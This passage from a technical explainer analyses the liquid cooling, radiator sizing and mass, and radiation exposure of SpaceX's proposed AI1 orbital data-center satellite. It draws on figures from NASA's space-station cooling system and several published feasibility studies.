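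Warm liquid would flow from the cold plates through flexible hoses into the unfolded radiator panels. Tubes in the panels would spread the heat across the surface, which would emit it as infrared radiation, and a pump would send the cooled liquid back to the chips. SpaceX and Nvidia have confirmed only parts of this path.

| Part of the circuit | Its job | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cold plates | Take heat from the chips | Inferred from Nvidia's ground racks |
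| Pumps | Keep the liquid moving | SpaceX promises "redundant" loops |
| Accumulator | Gives the liquid room to expand and keeps it under pressure | Inferred from other spacecraft |
| Flexible hoses or joints | Carry liquid into panels that unfold | Inferred |
| Radiator panels | Emit the heat | SpaceX: deployable, with liquid inside |
| Bypass valve | Keeps the liquid from getting too cold | Inferred from other spacecraft |
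| Shielding | Protects against micrometeoroids and debris | SpaceX |

The confirmed items come from SpaceX's June presentation, according to *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* (Kenney, 2026) and Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*. Nvidia says it provides the computing system and its partners provide the spacecraft and the cooling, so SpaceX is probably responsible for everything beyond the payload's liquid connectors.

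Neither company has named the coolant. TechSpot considers ammonia more plausible than water, but that is the reporter's judgment.

When critics questioned the cooling in March, Musk pointed to SpaceX's fleet of more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite*. However, each Starlink satellite handles only a fraction as much heat as AI1.

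### How much liquid has to flow

One formula determines the flow:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Water's specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by 1°C, is 4.18 kilojoules. If the water warms by 10°C as it passes the chips, carrying away 120 kW takes a flow of 2.9 kg per second, or about a bathtub of water every minute. A 20°C rise halves the flow to 1.4 kg per second. At Musk's later ratings, a 10°C rise would require 4.2 kg per second for the 175 kW average and 6 kg per second for the 250 kW peak.

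The radiators shed more heat when the liquid's temperature rises less as it cools the chips. If the liquid leaves the chips at 54°C, as in the GB300 rack, the radiator averages about 49°C with a 10°C rise and about 44°C with a 20°C rise. The warmer panel sheds about 6 percent more heat from the same area. But halving the rise requires doubling the flow, which roughly quadruples the pressure drop through the same pipes, so the pumps need about eight times the power.

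Wider pipes need less pumping power but hold more liquid. The table shows this trade-off for 40 m of smooth, straight pipe carrying 2.9 kg of water per second. That length is enough to run the height of AI1 and back.

| Inside diameter | Water in the pipe | Power lost to friction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 28 kg | 0.50 kW |
| 4 cm | 50 kg | 0.13 kW |

If the pumps are 50 percent efficient, the narrower pipe needs an extra 0.75 kW of electricity. Supplying that takes about 3 m² of solar array, which weighs perhaps 3 to 6 kg, but the narrower pipe holds 22 kg less water. A satellite designer therefore has reason to choose narrower pipes than a data center designer would, up to the point where fast-moving liquid starts to erode the metal.

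The liquid can also absorb short bursts of heat. If the coolant and panels amount to 100 kg of water and 300 kg of aluminum, an extra 30 kW, the difference between AI1's average and peak ratings in June, would warm them by 1°C every 23 seconds. A loop that could safely warm by another 10°C could absorb this extra heat for about four minutes. After that the payload would have to slow down, even if it had enough electricity. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) also points out this limit.

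### Pumped liquid, boiling liquid and heat pipes

The coolant stays liquid throughout a single-phase loop, but in a two-phase loop it boils in the cold plates and condenses in the radiators. Boiling absorbs far more heat per kilogram than warming does. A kilogram of ammonia absorbs about 1,050 kilojoules as it boils at 50°C, compared with 49 kilojoules as it warms by 10°C. If half the ammonia boiled, a flow of 0.23 kg per second, about a tenth of the single-phase flow, could carry 120 kW. The temperature also stays nearly constant as the ammonia boils and condenses, which keeps the whole radiator hot.

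A boiling coolant is difficult to control. AI1 would have to divide the flow among at least 72 cold plates. The plate under the busiest chip produces the most vapor, which impedes the incoming liquid, so the chip that needs the most coolant can end up with the least. The pump also needs pure liquid at its inlet, and in weightlessness vapor doesn't separate from liquid by itself.

NASA planned to cool Space Station Freedom with two-phase loops, in which ammonia boils, as *Space Station External Thermal Control System Design and Operational Overview* (1992) describes. It later redesigned Freedom as the International Space Station and replaced the three two-phase loops with two single-phase ones, according to *International Space Station Alpha External Thermal Control System Overview*. Two-phase loops have since worked in orbit on a particle detector attached to the station and on at least two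 commercial satellites, but single-phase liquid is the safer choice for a first design.

A heat pipe needs no pump. It is a sealed tube in which liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, and a porous wick draws the liquid back to the hot end. A loop heat pipe, which has separate channels for vapor and liquid, works over longer distances. Each loop heat pipe typically carries a few hundred watts to a few kilowatts, so AI1 would need dozens or more.

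Engineers can also combine the two approaches. *Multiple Loop Heat Pipe Radiator for Variable Heat Rejection in Future Spacecraft* (Van Velson, Tarau and colleagues, 2015) describes a radiator in which several loop heat pipes take heat from a single-phase pumped loop and shed it. Changing the liquid's flow past each heat pipe varies the heat rejection widely. A puncture in such a radiator disables one heat pipe and leaves the pumped loop intact. SpaceX's phrase "liquid radiators" suggests that AI1's coolant flows through the panels themselves.

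### Which coolant AI1 could use

The flow figures below are calculated for 120 kW and a 10°C rise, using typical properties of each liquid at about 45°C.

| Coolant | Mass flow | Volume flow | Freezes at | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2.9 kg/s | 174 liters/min | 0°C | Freezes easily |
| Half water, half ethylene glycol | 3.5 kg/s | 200 liters/min | −37°C | Thick when cold |
| Ammonia | 2.4 kg/s | 260 liters/min | −78°C | High pressure, toxic |
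| Fluorinated dielectric fluid | 10 kg/s | 410 liters/min | −90°C or lower | Heavy, carries little heat |

Dielectric fluids don't conduct electricity, so a leak wouldn't short-circuit the electronics. Water and glycol mixtures can cause a short circuit, even if the water starts out pure, because it picks up dissolved material from the pipes. But a dielectric loop would need more than three times the mass flow of a water loop, which is a serious drawback on a satellite.

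Ammonia's toxicity would matter much less on AI1 than on the space station because AI1 has no crew, though workers who fill the loop would still need protection. Pressure is a bigger obstacle, because at 54°C ammonia stays liquid only above about 330 psi, or 22 times atmospheric pressure. The station's loops normally run at 300 psi, according to NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021), and they supply their ammonia at 2.8°C. Damp ammonia also attacks copper, the usual material for cold plates.

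SpaceX could avoid both problems by using two liquids, as the station does. Water circulates inside the station's cabin and passes its heat to ammonia outside through heat exchangers, in which the two liquids flow through alternating thin layers. In AI1, a water-glycol mixture could run past the chips at low pressure while ammonia ran through the radiators. This would add a second set of pumps, and the heat exchanger would make the radiators a few degrees cooler than the chip loop. A single water-glycol loop would be simpler, provided SpaceX can keep it from freezing.

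### The space station's pumps

The International Space Station has the best-documented record for this kind of cooling. Its two main ammonia loops can carry 35 kW each, or 70 kW together. One AI1 satellite would have to move 120 kW, about 1.7 times as much. Each station loop circulates slightly more than 1 kg of ammonia per second, which warms by about 7°C at full load. If its coolant warmed by 20°C, AI1 could carry its 120 kW with about 10 to 20 percent more flow than one station loop.

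The space station's cooling hardware is too heavy for SpaceX to copy directly. By NASA's figures, the pump module, ammonia tank and nitrogen tank for one station loop weigh about 1,070 kg, at least half of AI1's estimated total mass. The station needs tanks that can refill its loops and modules that astronauts can replace, but AI1 can do without both.

The station's large pumps began work in December 2006. On 31 July 2010 the one in Loop A failed after a circuit breaker tripped, and the station lost half of its main cooling. The Associated Press (2010) called the failure premature. Astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace the 780-pound module, partly because ammonia leaked from a connector during the first. Investigators initially suspected an electrical fault. After a space shuttle brought the pump back to Earth, they identified five possible forces on its bearings that the designers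 hadn't accounted for, according to *ISS Ammonia Pump Failure, Recovery, and Lesson Learned A Hydrodynamic Bearing Perspective*.

The replacement module failed on 11 December 2013. This time the pump kept running, but a valve that mixes cold ammonia from the radiators with warm ammonia stopped moving properly. The loop became too cold to use, as *Space Station Suffers Cooling System Shutdown, Some Systems Offline* reported. Astronauts installed another module in two spacewalks, and controllers restarted the loop the same night, according to Nature World News' *International Space Station in Good Shape Following Multiple Spacewalks to Repair It* (2013).

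Two failures in seven years with two pumps running works out to one failure for every seven years of pump operation. At that rate, a single pump would have about a 49 percent chance of lasting five years. With one spare, the chance of still having a working pump would rise to 84 percent, and with two spares, to 96 percent. These estimates assume that failures are random, that spares don't wear out while idle and that the switchover always works. Two failures are also too few to give a reliable rate. Morton, Jurick and colleagues report in *International Space Station Active Thermal Control Sub-System On-Orbit Pump Performance and Reliability* that the station's smaller ammonia pumps have been in service since December 2000. Still, the estimates show why AI1 needs spare pumps.

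SpaceX promises redundant loops but hasn't said how much heat each can carry. If either loop can carry the full load, AI1 could lose one and keep working normally. If each carries half, as on the station, losing one would limit the payload to about 60 kW. SpaceX can tolerate failures that NASA can't, because losing one satellite out of thousands endangers nobody and barely reduces the constellation's capacity.

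### Leaks, bubbles, freezing and stuck joints

A slow leak drains the accumulator first, and the pumps keep working until the pressure falls too low. NASA launched about 290 kg of ammonia in each of the International Space Station's two tanks, partly to replace losses. In May 2013 the crew saw white flakes of ammonia drifting away and went outside to replace a pump unit they suspected of leaking. AI1 would have only the liquid it carried at launch, which favors welded pipes with as few connectors as possible.

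**Punctures.** A micrometeoroid or piece of debris could empty a loop much faster. Ammonia at 20 times atmospheric pressure would escape through a 1 mm hole at roughly a kilogram a minute. Shielding the pipes helps, but heavy shielding over a radiator's surface would block its heat. The station therefore has valves that isolate a damaged radiator from the rest of its loop. In 2009 NASA used one to shut off and empty a radiator circuit with a damaged panel, although it had no evidence of a leak. Similar valves on AI1 would keep a punctured radiator from draining the whole loop, so the satellite would lose only part of its cooling.

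Bubbles don't rise in orbit, so one can lodge in a cold plate and leave part of a chip uncooled, or reach the pump and interrupt the flow. To prevent bubbles, engineers can remove dissolved gas from the coolant before filling the loop and keep the pressure high enough that the coolant doesn't boil. In the International Space Station's accumulator, nitrogen presses on a flexible metal bellows, which pressurizes the ammonia coolant without letting the gas mix with it.

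The water could freeze if the chips shut down, because the radiators would keep shedding heat. With the same 100 kg of water and 300 kg of aluminum as before, the loop could fall from its working temperature to 0°C in under ten minutes after a complete shutdown. Even with the payload idling at 40 kW, the radiators might fall below freezing. AI1 would need a bypass that sends liquid around the radiators, an antifreeze mixture, or both. The station has a bypass, electric heaters and radiator tubes that can survive freezing.

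While engineers worked on the failed valve in 2013, nobody noticed that a heat exchanger serving Europe's Columbus laboratory was still getting colder, according to NASA's *ISS Columbus Heat Exchanger Close Call Investigation Case Study*. Frozen water could have burst the exchanger and released ammonia into the cabin. On AI1 a burst would endanger only the hardware, but software would have to catch the problem within minutes.

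If a joint sticks and a radiator doesn't unfold, its panels face each other and shed little heat, so AI1 would have to run at reduced power or not at all. The International Space Station's main radiators also turn throughout each orbit, on joints that weigh 420 kg each and carry ammonia through flexible hoses. AI1 may not need turning joints. In an orbit along the line between day and night, the Sun stays in nearly the same direction relative to the satellite, so fixed radiators could stay edge-on to it. Their joints would have to move only once, to unfold them. The station's early cooling system used radiators that unfolded but didn't turn.

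### Does AI1 need a tenth of the cooling power?

SpaceX promises to cut the electricity used for cooling to a tenth, because its satellites need no chillers, cooling towers, fans or dry coolers (outdoor radiators with fans).

The pumps would be the largest power draw in AI1's cooling system. Suppose the water warms by 10°C and the whole loop, including cold plates and radiators, has a pressure drop of 3 bar (44 psi). Pumps that are 50 percent efficient would then draw about 1.7 kW, or 1.5 percent of the payload's power. If the water warmed by 20°C in the same pipes, they would draw only about 0.2 kW.

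Ground data centers vary widely. The percentages below are assumed values for three types.

| Data center on the ground | Cooling power for 120 kW of computing | A tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers and air cooling, 30 percent | 36 kW | 3.6 kW |
| Efficient modern site, 10 percent | 12 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Warm liquid and dry coolers, 4 percent | 4.8 kW | 0.5 kW |

SpaceX's claim holds easily against the first type and could hold against the second. The third is the fairest comparison, because Nvidia designed the ground version of the Vera Rubin rack for coolant at 45°C, according to Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level*, and coolant that warm rarely needs a chiller. Compared with such a center, AI1 might use between a twentieth and a third of the cooling power, depending on its flow rate and pipes.

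The station's older pumps would do worse. The system that cools its solar power equipment has two pump units that draw 275 watts each and a radiator that can shed up to 14 kW, so the pumps draw about 4 percent of the heat the radiator can shed. At that ratio, AI1's payload would need 4.7 kW for pumping, which would save almost nothing compared with the best ground data centers. SpaceX should be able to do better, since larger pumps are usually more efficient, but it hasn't published its pumps' power draw or said which ground data center it used for comparison.

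Even a tenfold saving would be only about 11 kW per satellite compared with the efficient modern site, or 9 percent of the payload's average power. To get that saving, AI1 has to carry its radiators into orbit.

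## How large and how hot the radiators must be

AI1's radiators shed heat as infrared radiation. Every warm surface gives off infrared, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law determines how much:

heat shed = emissivity × 5.67×10⁻⁸ × emitting area × temperature⁴ − heat absorbed

Heat is in watts, area in square meters and temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. Emissivity is the fraction of a perfect emitter's heat that a surface radiates at the same temperature, about 0.9 for good white radiator paint. The emitting area includes every face that radiates, so a 1 m² panel with both faces open to space counts as 2 m².

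Temperature matters most because the heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A panel at 80°C emits about twice as much as the same panel at 20°C. A hotter radiator can therefore be smaller and lighter, but the coolant must be cooler than the chips, which limits how hot the radiator can be.

### Which area SpaceX means

SpaceX gives AI1 up to 110 m² of radiators. That figure could be the area of the panels or the total surface that radiates. The table shows how hot the radiators would have to be in each case, assuming an emissivity of 0.9 and no absorbed heat.

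| Emitting area | Shedding 120 kW | Shedding 150 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 220 m² (110 m² of panels, both faces) | 48°C | 67°C |
| 110 m² in total | 109°C | 131°C |

Radiators at 48°C would suit the chips well, but radiators at 109°C couldn't cool them without a heat pump, because heat flows only from hotter to colder and the chips would have to be above 109°C. Modern AI chips automatically slow down at around 83 to 85°C, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by Forethought, a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI.

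The 110 m² that Tom's Hardware and Notebookcheck both report without explanation is the area of the radiator panels. The panels emit from both sides, so AI1 has about 220 m² of emitting surface. In the June video, Musk describes "double-sided radiators" that shed about 1,400 watts per square meter, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026). Over 110 m² that comes to 154 kW, just above the payload's peak power. If Musk had meant 1,400 watts from each face, the panels would have to be at 134°C.

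In the same video, Dahl said the radiators were about the same size as the solar arrays on Starlink V3. Forethought puts those arrays at 257 m², more than twice the area of AI1's panels. But Dahl was speaking loosely, and Musk's figures match the peak power too closely to be a coincidence.

### How hot the coolant can be

A double-sided panel that sheds 1,400 watts per square meter has to be at 69°C, even if it absorbs no heat. Musk called the figure "a very achievable goal". He is right about the radiator, since metal and carbon fiber both easily withstand 69°C, but the chips make the goal harder to meet.

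A GB300 rack accepts coolant at up to 45°C and returns it at about 55°C, for an average of 50°C. Nvidia also designed the ground version of the Vera Rubin rack for coolant at 45°C. Systems Thinking Collection, a newsletter, gives a range of 35 to 45°C for the liquid entering the cold plates of standard hardware. Forethought estimates that coolant usually runs 15 to 25°C cooler than the chip, which it says limits useful coolant temperatures to perhaps 40 to 60°C.

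Musk seems to expect that the chips can run hotter. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes a January post on X in which he claimed that GPUs are designed to operate at 370 K, or 97°C. Even if that is correct, it is the temperature of the chip. The coolant is usually 15 to 25°C cooler, so it would have to stay between 72 and 82°C. If the chips start to slow down at 83 to 85°C, as Forethought reports, the coolant would have to be cooler still.

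### Heat from Earth, the Sun and the solar arrays

The radiators must shed the heat they absorb as well as the payload's. The largest source of absorbed heat is Earth, which emits about 240 watts of infrared per square meter. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, so any coating that kept this heat out would also make the radiator worse at emitting its own.

At 600 km, a panel standing upright absorbs about 40 percent less of Earth's heat across both faces than one lying parallel to the ground. Earth fills a quarter of the view from each face of the upright panel, compared with 84 percent of the view from the lower face of the flat one.

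Direct sunlight would be a much larger load, 1,361 watts per square meter, if it struck the panels squarely. Musk said the radiators would be "knife edge to the sun", so almost none would reach their faces. AI1's orbit makes this fairly easy. Earth still reflects some sunlight onto the radiators, but less than in most orbits because the satellite flies over the line between day and night, where the ground is dimly lit.

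The solar arrays are also warm, at about 45°C, because they turn 18 percent of the sunlight into electricity and keep most of the rest as heat. Radiator panels that stand edge-on to the Sun are at right angles to the arrays, so they may face the arrays' warm backs. Radiator panels can also face each other, which a single flat radiator avoids. If two square panels meet at a right angle, each inner face sends about a fifth of its heat into the other panel instead of into space.

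The next table gives estimates of the heat an upright panel absorbs, assuming that the arrays fill a tenth of each face's view, the satellite's pointing is off by 5 degrees and no radiator panel faces another. The value for reflected sunlight is the average for the whole Earth, which is somewhat high for this orbit.

| Source, in watts per m² of face | New coating | Worn coating |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's infrared | 54 | 54 |
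| Backs of the solar arrays | 44 | 44 |
| Sunlight reflected by Earth | 15 | 31 |
| Direct sunlight, averaged over both faces | 9 | 18 |
| Total | 122 | 147 |

Over 220 m², the total is about 27 kW with a new coating and 32 kW with a worn one.

White coatings suit radiators because they absorb little sunlight and emit infrared well. A new one may absorb only 15 percent of the sunlight that reaches it while emitting infrared at 90 percent of the maximum. Over the years, ultraviolet light, charged particles and vapors from the satellite's materials darken the coating. The worn coating in the table absorbs 30 percent of sunlight but emits infrared as well as a new one.

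Wear adds only about 5 kW because the panels are edge-on to the Sun. If a fault turned one worn face toward the Sun, the panels would absorb an extra 45 kW, more than a third of the payload's average power. The satellite would then have to cut the chips' power within minutes.

### The temperatures again, with absorbed heat

Temperature also varies across each panel, because the liquid cools as it flows through and the surface between two tubes is cooler than the surface directly above one. The last two rows below assume that the panels emit 90 percent of the heat they would if their entire surface were at the coolant's average temperature.

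| Assumptions | Coolant at 120 kW | Coolant at 150 kW |
|---|---|---|
| No absorbed heat, even panels | 48°C | 67°C |
| Absorbed heat, even panels | 65°C | 81°C |
| Absorbed heat, uneven panels | 74°C | 91°C |
| The same with a worn coating | 77°C | 93°C |

AI1 could shed the heat from its average load with 110 m² of panels only if its coolant averaged about 74°C, about 24°C hotter than in a GB300 rack. A chip that slows down at 84°C could then get only 10°C hotter than the coolant before slowing down, less than Forethought's usual gap of 15 to 25°C. Under these assumptions, AI1 could run at peak load only in bursts short enough for the coolant and panels to absorb the extra heat.

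Several of these assumptions are rough, and SpaceX can improve on some of them. But even if it kept the arrays out of the radiators' view, pointed the panels perfectly and spread heat so well that they emitted 95 percent of the ideal amount, the coolant would still average about 62°C. Under the original assumptions, AI1's panels could shed about 83 kW with coolant at 50°C, as on the ground. So the June design seems to need either hotter coolant than Nvidia's ground racks accept or more than 110 m² of radiator.

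Forethought's own formula gives a lower temperature than the table. By that formula, a panel sheds 866 watts per square meter at 40°C and 1,485 at 80°C, so shedding Musk's 1,400 watts would take about 75°C. The formula understates the heat absorbed from Earth's infrared, because it assumes that the white paint reflects infrared as well as it reflects sunlight. But it overstates the heat from the Sun, because it assumes full sunlight on one face, which AI1 would avoid. These two effects nearly cancel out. Most of the remaining difference from the table comes from the solar arrays and the uneven panels, which the formula leaves out.

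### Hotter chips, a heat pump or more panels

Systems Thinking Collection lists three ways to close a gap between the temperature chips can tolerate and the temperature radiators need. Engineers can change the hardware to tolerate higher temperatures, add a heat pump or build bigger radiators.

Running the chips hotter saves the most weight but wears them out sooner. The newsletter considers running processors at 100°C and replacing them every other year, but finds it unlikely. At that temperature more current leaks through the transistors, so the chip uses more power for the same work, and the metal traces inside it slowly degrade. An AI1's chips can't be replaced. Better cold plates are a safer way to save weight, because they reduce the temperature difference between chip and coolant. Running the chips below full power also reduces this difference, which is proportional to the heat they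 produce.

A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, would take heat from coolant at 50°C and deliver it to the radiators at about 90°C. At half the maximum efficiency that physics allows, moving 120 kW of heat would take about 30 kW of electricity, a fifth of what AI1's arrays produced in the June design. The radiators would also have to shed those 30 kW. Forethought concluded that the drawbacks of heat pumps outweigh their benefits.

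Adding radiator panels looks like a better choice than adding a heat pump. Under the same assumptions, shedding 120 kW with coolant at 50°C takes about 158 m² of panels, 48 m² more than SpaceX announced. At the panel weights Forethought assumes, the extra area would weigh 115 to 175 kg. The solar arrays to run a heat pump would weigh about 260 kg if they weighed as much per square metre as Starlink V3's do by Forethought's figures, and the pump would add to that.

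Other published estimates also exceed 110 m². Forethought's figures imply 139 m² of panels at 40°C and 190 m² at 20°C. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that a megawatt of computing needs 2,500 m² of effective radiator area. That scales to 300 m² for 120 kW, or 150 m² of panels if "effective" means both faces count. SpaceX's radiators are smaller because the company assumes they will run hotter.

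The 110 m² radiator figure dates from before Musk raised the satellite's power ratings in July. At 1,400 watts per square meter, the new average of 175 kW needs 125 m² and the new peak of 250 kW needs 179 m². With coolant at 50°C, the average needs about 230 m².

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a more radical design with no separate radiator. The chips would be spread across the backs of the solar panels, which would shed the heat where it is produced, with no moving parts. This is thermally sound, because AI1's 600 m² of arrays would warm from about 45°C to about 63°C if they also had to shed the computers' heat. But the copper links that let 72 GPUs work as one machine reach only a couple of meters, so chips spread over 600 m² would need a different network. SpaceX and Nvidia have instead packed the GPUs more tightly.

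### Why the space station needs so much more area

Skeptics often compare AI1 with the International Space Station. The station's main radiators shed roughly 70 kW from 422 m² of panels, according to Tom's Hardware, which credits SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's own article, *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), gives the area as 325 m². The station therefore sheds about 166 watts per square meter of panel if the larger area is right, or 215 if the smaller one is. AI1 would have to shed about 1,090 watts per square meter at its average load, five to seven times as much.

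Most of the difference comes from temperature. The station's main loops supply ammonia at 2.8°C, and it warms by about 7°C at full load, so if all of it flowed through the radiators, they would average about 6°C. At that temperature, AI1's panels would shed about 317 watts per square meter, assuming the same absorbed heat and unevenness as before. They need coolant at 74°C to shed 1,090 watts per square meter, so the higher temperature accounts for a factor of 3.4.

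That factor is so large partly because panels also absorb heat, which offsets 44 percent of what a panel emits at 6°C but only 18 percent at 74°C.

The remaining factor, between 1.5 and 1.9, comes from the station's design and surroundings. Warm modules and large solar arrays are near its radiators, and NASA had to allow for worn coatings and damaged panels on a station with a crew. SpaceX can accept smaller margins on a satellite it plans to replace.

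Temperature may explain even more of the gap. Forethought reports that the ammonia leaves the station's radiators at about −40°C, which is possible because a valve mixes it with warmer ammonia before it returns to the equipment. If it were also that cold at full load, the radiators would average about −15°C and the temperature difference would explain the whole gap. Either way, the station's radiators need more area because they are cold, and AI1 can use less as long as its chips accept warmer coolant.

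### How much the radiators weigh

Engineers compare radiators by the heat they shed per kilogram. The figures below include pipes and pumps, except possibly the first and last, whose sources don't list the parts included.

| Radiator | Watts per kg | Mass for 120 kW | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 13 | 9,200 kg | In use |
| High-conductivity carbon panels | about 90 | 1,300 kg | NASA tested panels on the ground |
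| Forethought, cautious case at 20°C | 175 | 690 kg | Estimate |
| Forethought, better case at 40°C | 360 | 330 kg | Estimate |
| Small radiators for a tethered data center | 400 | 300 kg | Preliminary design |

The first four rows use Forethought's figures. The last comes from *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), which describes a 2 m by 3 m radiator that has a mass of 5 kg and sheds about 2 kW. AI1 would need 60 of these radiators.

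At the station's 13 watts per kilogram, the radiators would weigh more than four times as much as the whole satellite, which is estimated at 1.7 to 2.1 tons. That figure is too high for AI1, because the station's panels run cold as well as being heavy. They weigh about 13 kg per square meter, based on an area of 422 m². If SpaceX built AI1's 110 m² of radiators to the same weight per square meter and ran them hot, they would weigh 1.4 tons. That is still far too heavy, because the satellite's mass also has to include the solar arrays and the computer.

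Forethought assumes the radiators weigh 3.6 kg per square meter in its cautious case, with carbon fiber panels 1.5 mm thick, and 2.4 kg in its better case, with a 1 mm carbon fiber honeycomb. Both figures include an extra 50 percent for fluid loops, pumps and pipes. At those weights, AI1's 110 m² of radiator would weigh between 260 and 400 kg, a reasonable share of a two-ton satellite. The true weight is probably higher, because AI1 also needs hinges and shielding against debris, which Forethought doesn't mention in its allowance.

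Weight per square meter therefore matters more than the exact temperature. At 3.6 kg per square meter, SpaceX could enlarge the radiators to 158 m², run ordinary coolant through them and still stay under 600 kg. At the station's 13 kg per square meter, radiators of that size would weigh about as much as the entire satellite. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has flown radiators this light at the scale of an orbital data center.

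### The dispute over feasibility

In the June video, Musk said that cooling "is actually much easier in space than it is on Earth", because a satellite can radiate to a vacuum. SpaceX's Starmind page lists "Superior Cooling" among the satellite's advantages. Many engineers and bloggers disagree, and some dismiss the whole idea because of cooling alone.

Li, who wrote about orbital computing in June 2026, compares space to a thermos rather than a freezer. The vacuum in a thermos's walls keeps coffee hot by preventing heat loss through conduction and convection, and a satellite sits in a far better vacuum. Li accepts the argument for solar power in orbit but thinks cooling will decide whether any of the plans work. The comparison corrects a common mistake, because the low temperature of space contributes almost nothing to cooling. But a thermos also has a silvered lining that blocks radiation,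 whereas a radiator has a coating that helps it radiate heat. Physics doesn't rule AI1 out, since its panels would shed the heat of 120 kW of computing at 74°C, with all the losses included.

Nishball and colleagues make a stronger argument, based on cost. They call cooling "the largest structural constraint for orbital compute" and put the price of the station's system at $340 million to $500 million, but they concede that the technology is 30 years old, that its budget was bloated and that costs have fallen considerably since. In their base case, computing in orbit costs more than four times as much as on the ground in 2026. It reaches parity around 2040, and only if radiators, solar arrays and launches all become much cheaper.

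Turyshev's figures are the hardest to reconcile with SpaceX's, because they come from a full calculation for a modern satellite. In the base case, solar arrays, batteries and radiators together weigh 29.4 kg per kilowatt of computing. The rest of the spacecraft brings the total to between 34 and 59 kg. SpaceX's 70 kW per ton allows 14 kg per kilowatt for everything, including the computer. Turyshev's solar arrays are only slightly larger per kilowatt than AI1's, so SpaceX must be counting on much lighter arrays, radiators and batteries. It hasn't published the weights of these parts.

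In *AI datacenters in space do not have a cooling problem*, Goedecke questions the quick objection that heat makes data centers in space impossible. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, a 100-megawatt data center would need about 250,000 m² of radiators, or 2.5 m² per kilowatt, the same ratio as Turyshev's. Goedecke still finds such data centers wildly impractical because of their total mass, but cooling is a fairly minor part of that mass. The weights support this for AI1. Forethought gives 2.2 kg per square meter for Starlink V3's solar arrays. At that weight, 600 m² of arrays would weigh 1.3 tons, several times as much as light radiators.

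Forethought offers the most detailed defense. In its cautious scenario, radiators make up 13 percent of a satellite's mass and 4.5 percent of its total cost. In its middle scenario, they make up 8 percent of the mass and 2 percent of the cost, which is less than a ground data center spends on cooling over a similar period. Those shares depend on panels that nobody has flown, so Forethought also estimates the extra cost if engineers can't improve on the station's design. Its figure is just over $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, compared with about $3 billion for cooling on the ground. That looks too low, because at 13 watts per kilogram, a gigawatt of radiators weighs 77,000 tons and would cost $19 billion to launch at that price.

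Musk answers critics by pointing to Starlink. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, which appeared a month after the video, tries to quantify that argument. If a Starlink V2 Mini turned 40 kW of solar power into heat and shed it at 370 K, it would need 19 m² of double-sided radiator. Pictures of the satellite suggest that its radiators are two to three times smaller. The paper offers several explanations for the difference, including that the solar cells are less efficient than it assumed, and concludes that passive cooling of 100 kW "looks plausible".

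That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The calculation leaves out emissivity and absorbed heat, and it assumes the radiator runs at the temperature Musk gave for the chips. More likely, the radiators are small because the satellite sheds much less than 40 kW through them. Passive cooling also means carrying heat from the chips to the panels without pumps, and SpaceX has chosen pumped liquid for AI1. SpaceX has built thousands of radiators for Starlink and kept them working in orbit, but it has not yet shown that a light, unfolding panel full of hot liquid can shed 120 kW.

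SpaceX can test this on the prototypes planned for 2027. It would need to run the payload at 120 kW for many orbits, until temperatures stop rising, and then measure the temperature of the coolant entering the cold plates. If the coolant stays near 45°C, ordinary Nvidia hardware can run at full speed and the radiators perform better than estimated here. If it climbs toward 70°C, SpaceX will have to slow the chips, ask Nvidia for hardware that tolerates more heat or launch bigger panels.

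## How radiation damages chips and corrupts their work

The atmosphere shields chips on the ground from nearly all the fast particles that arrive from space, but at 600 km these particles pass through a satellite constantly. The energy they deposit slowly degrades the transistors in AI1's chips. A single particle can also flip a bit in the middle of a calculation, and occasionally one destroys a part.

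### Where the particles come from

At this height, most of the radiation that gets through thick shielding is protons trapped by Earth's magnetic field. They circle in the inner Van Allen belt, which peaks at around 3,000 to 4,000 km, according to Forethought. The magnetic field is slightly off-center, so the belt dips closest to the ground over Brazil and the South Atlantic. AI1 would cross this region, the South Atlantic Anomaly, several times a day, for perhaps 10 to 15 minutes at a time.

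Near the poles, Earth's magnetic field offers little protection. Electrons from the outer radiation belt reach low altitudes there, but a few millimeters of metal stop most of them, so they mainly affect solar cells and exposed wiring. Protons from solar storms are more dangerous for the chips. They arrive about an hour after an eruption and can keep coming for days, and AI1 would cross both polar regions on every orbit.

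Galactic cosmic rays come from outside the solar system. They are rare, but some are heavy nuclei such as iron, which leave a far denser trail of electric charge than a proton does. A satellite can't carry enough shielding to stop them all.

Engineers measure total ionizing dose in rads, each equal to a hundredth of a joule of absorbed energy per kilogram. The best public figures for AI chips come from Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for clusters of satellites that carry its TPUs. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) estimates that chips behind 10 mm of aluminum in a sun-synchronous orbit would absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in five years. The five-year dose would kill a person who received it all at once, but chips tolerate far more.

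Forethought assigns this estimate to an altitude of 550 km, while Google's example cluster flies at 650 km. The number of trapped protons grows about tenfold with every 300 km of altitude. At 600 km, AI1 would therefore receive about 100 rad a year if the 150 rad figure applies to 650 km, or about 220 if it applies to 550 km.

| Altitude | Dose per year behind 10 mm of aluminum | Dose in five years |
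|---|---|---|
| 400 km | about 50 rad | 250 rad |
| 550 km | about 150 rad | 750 rad |
| 600 km (calculated) | 100 to 220 rad | 500 to 1,100 rad |
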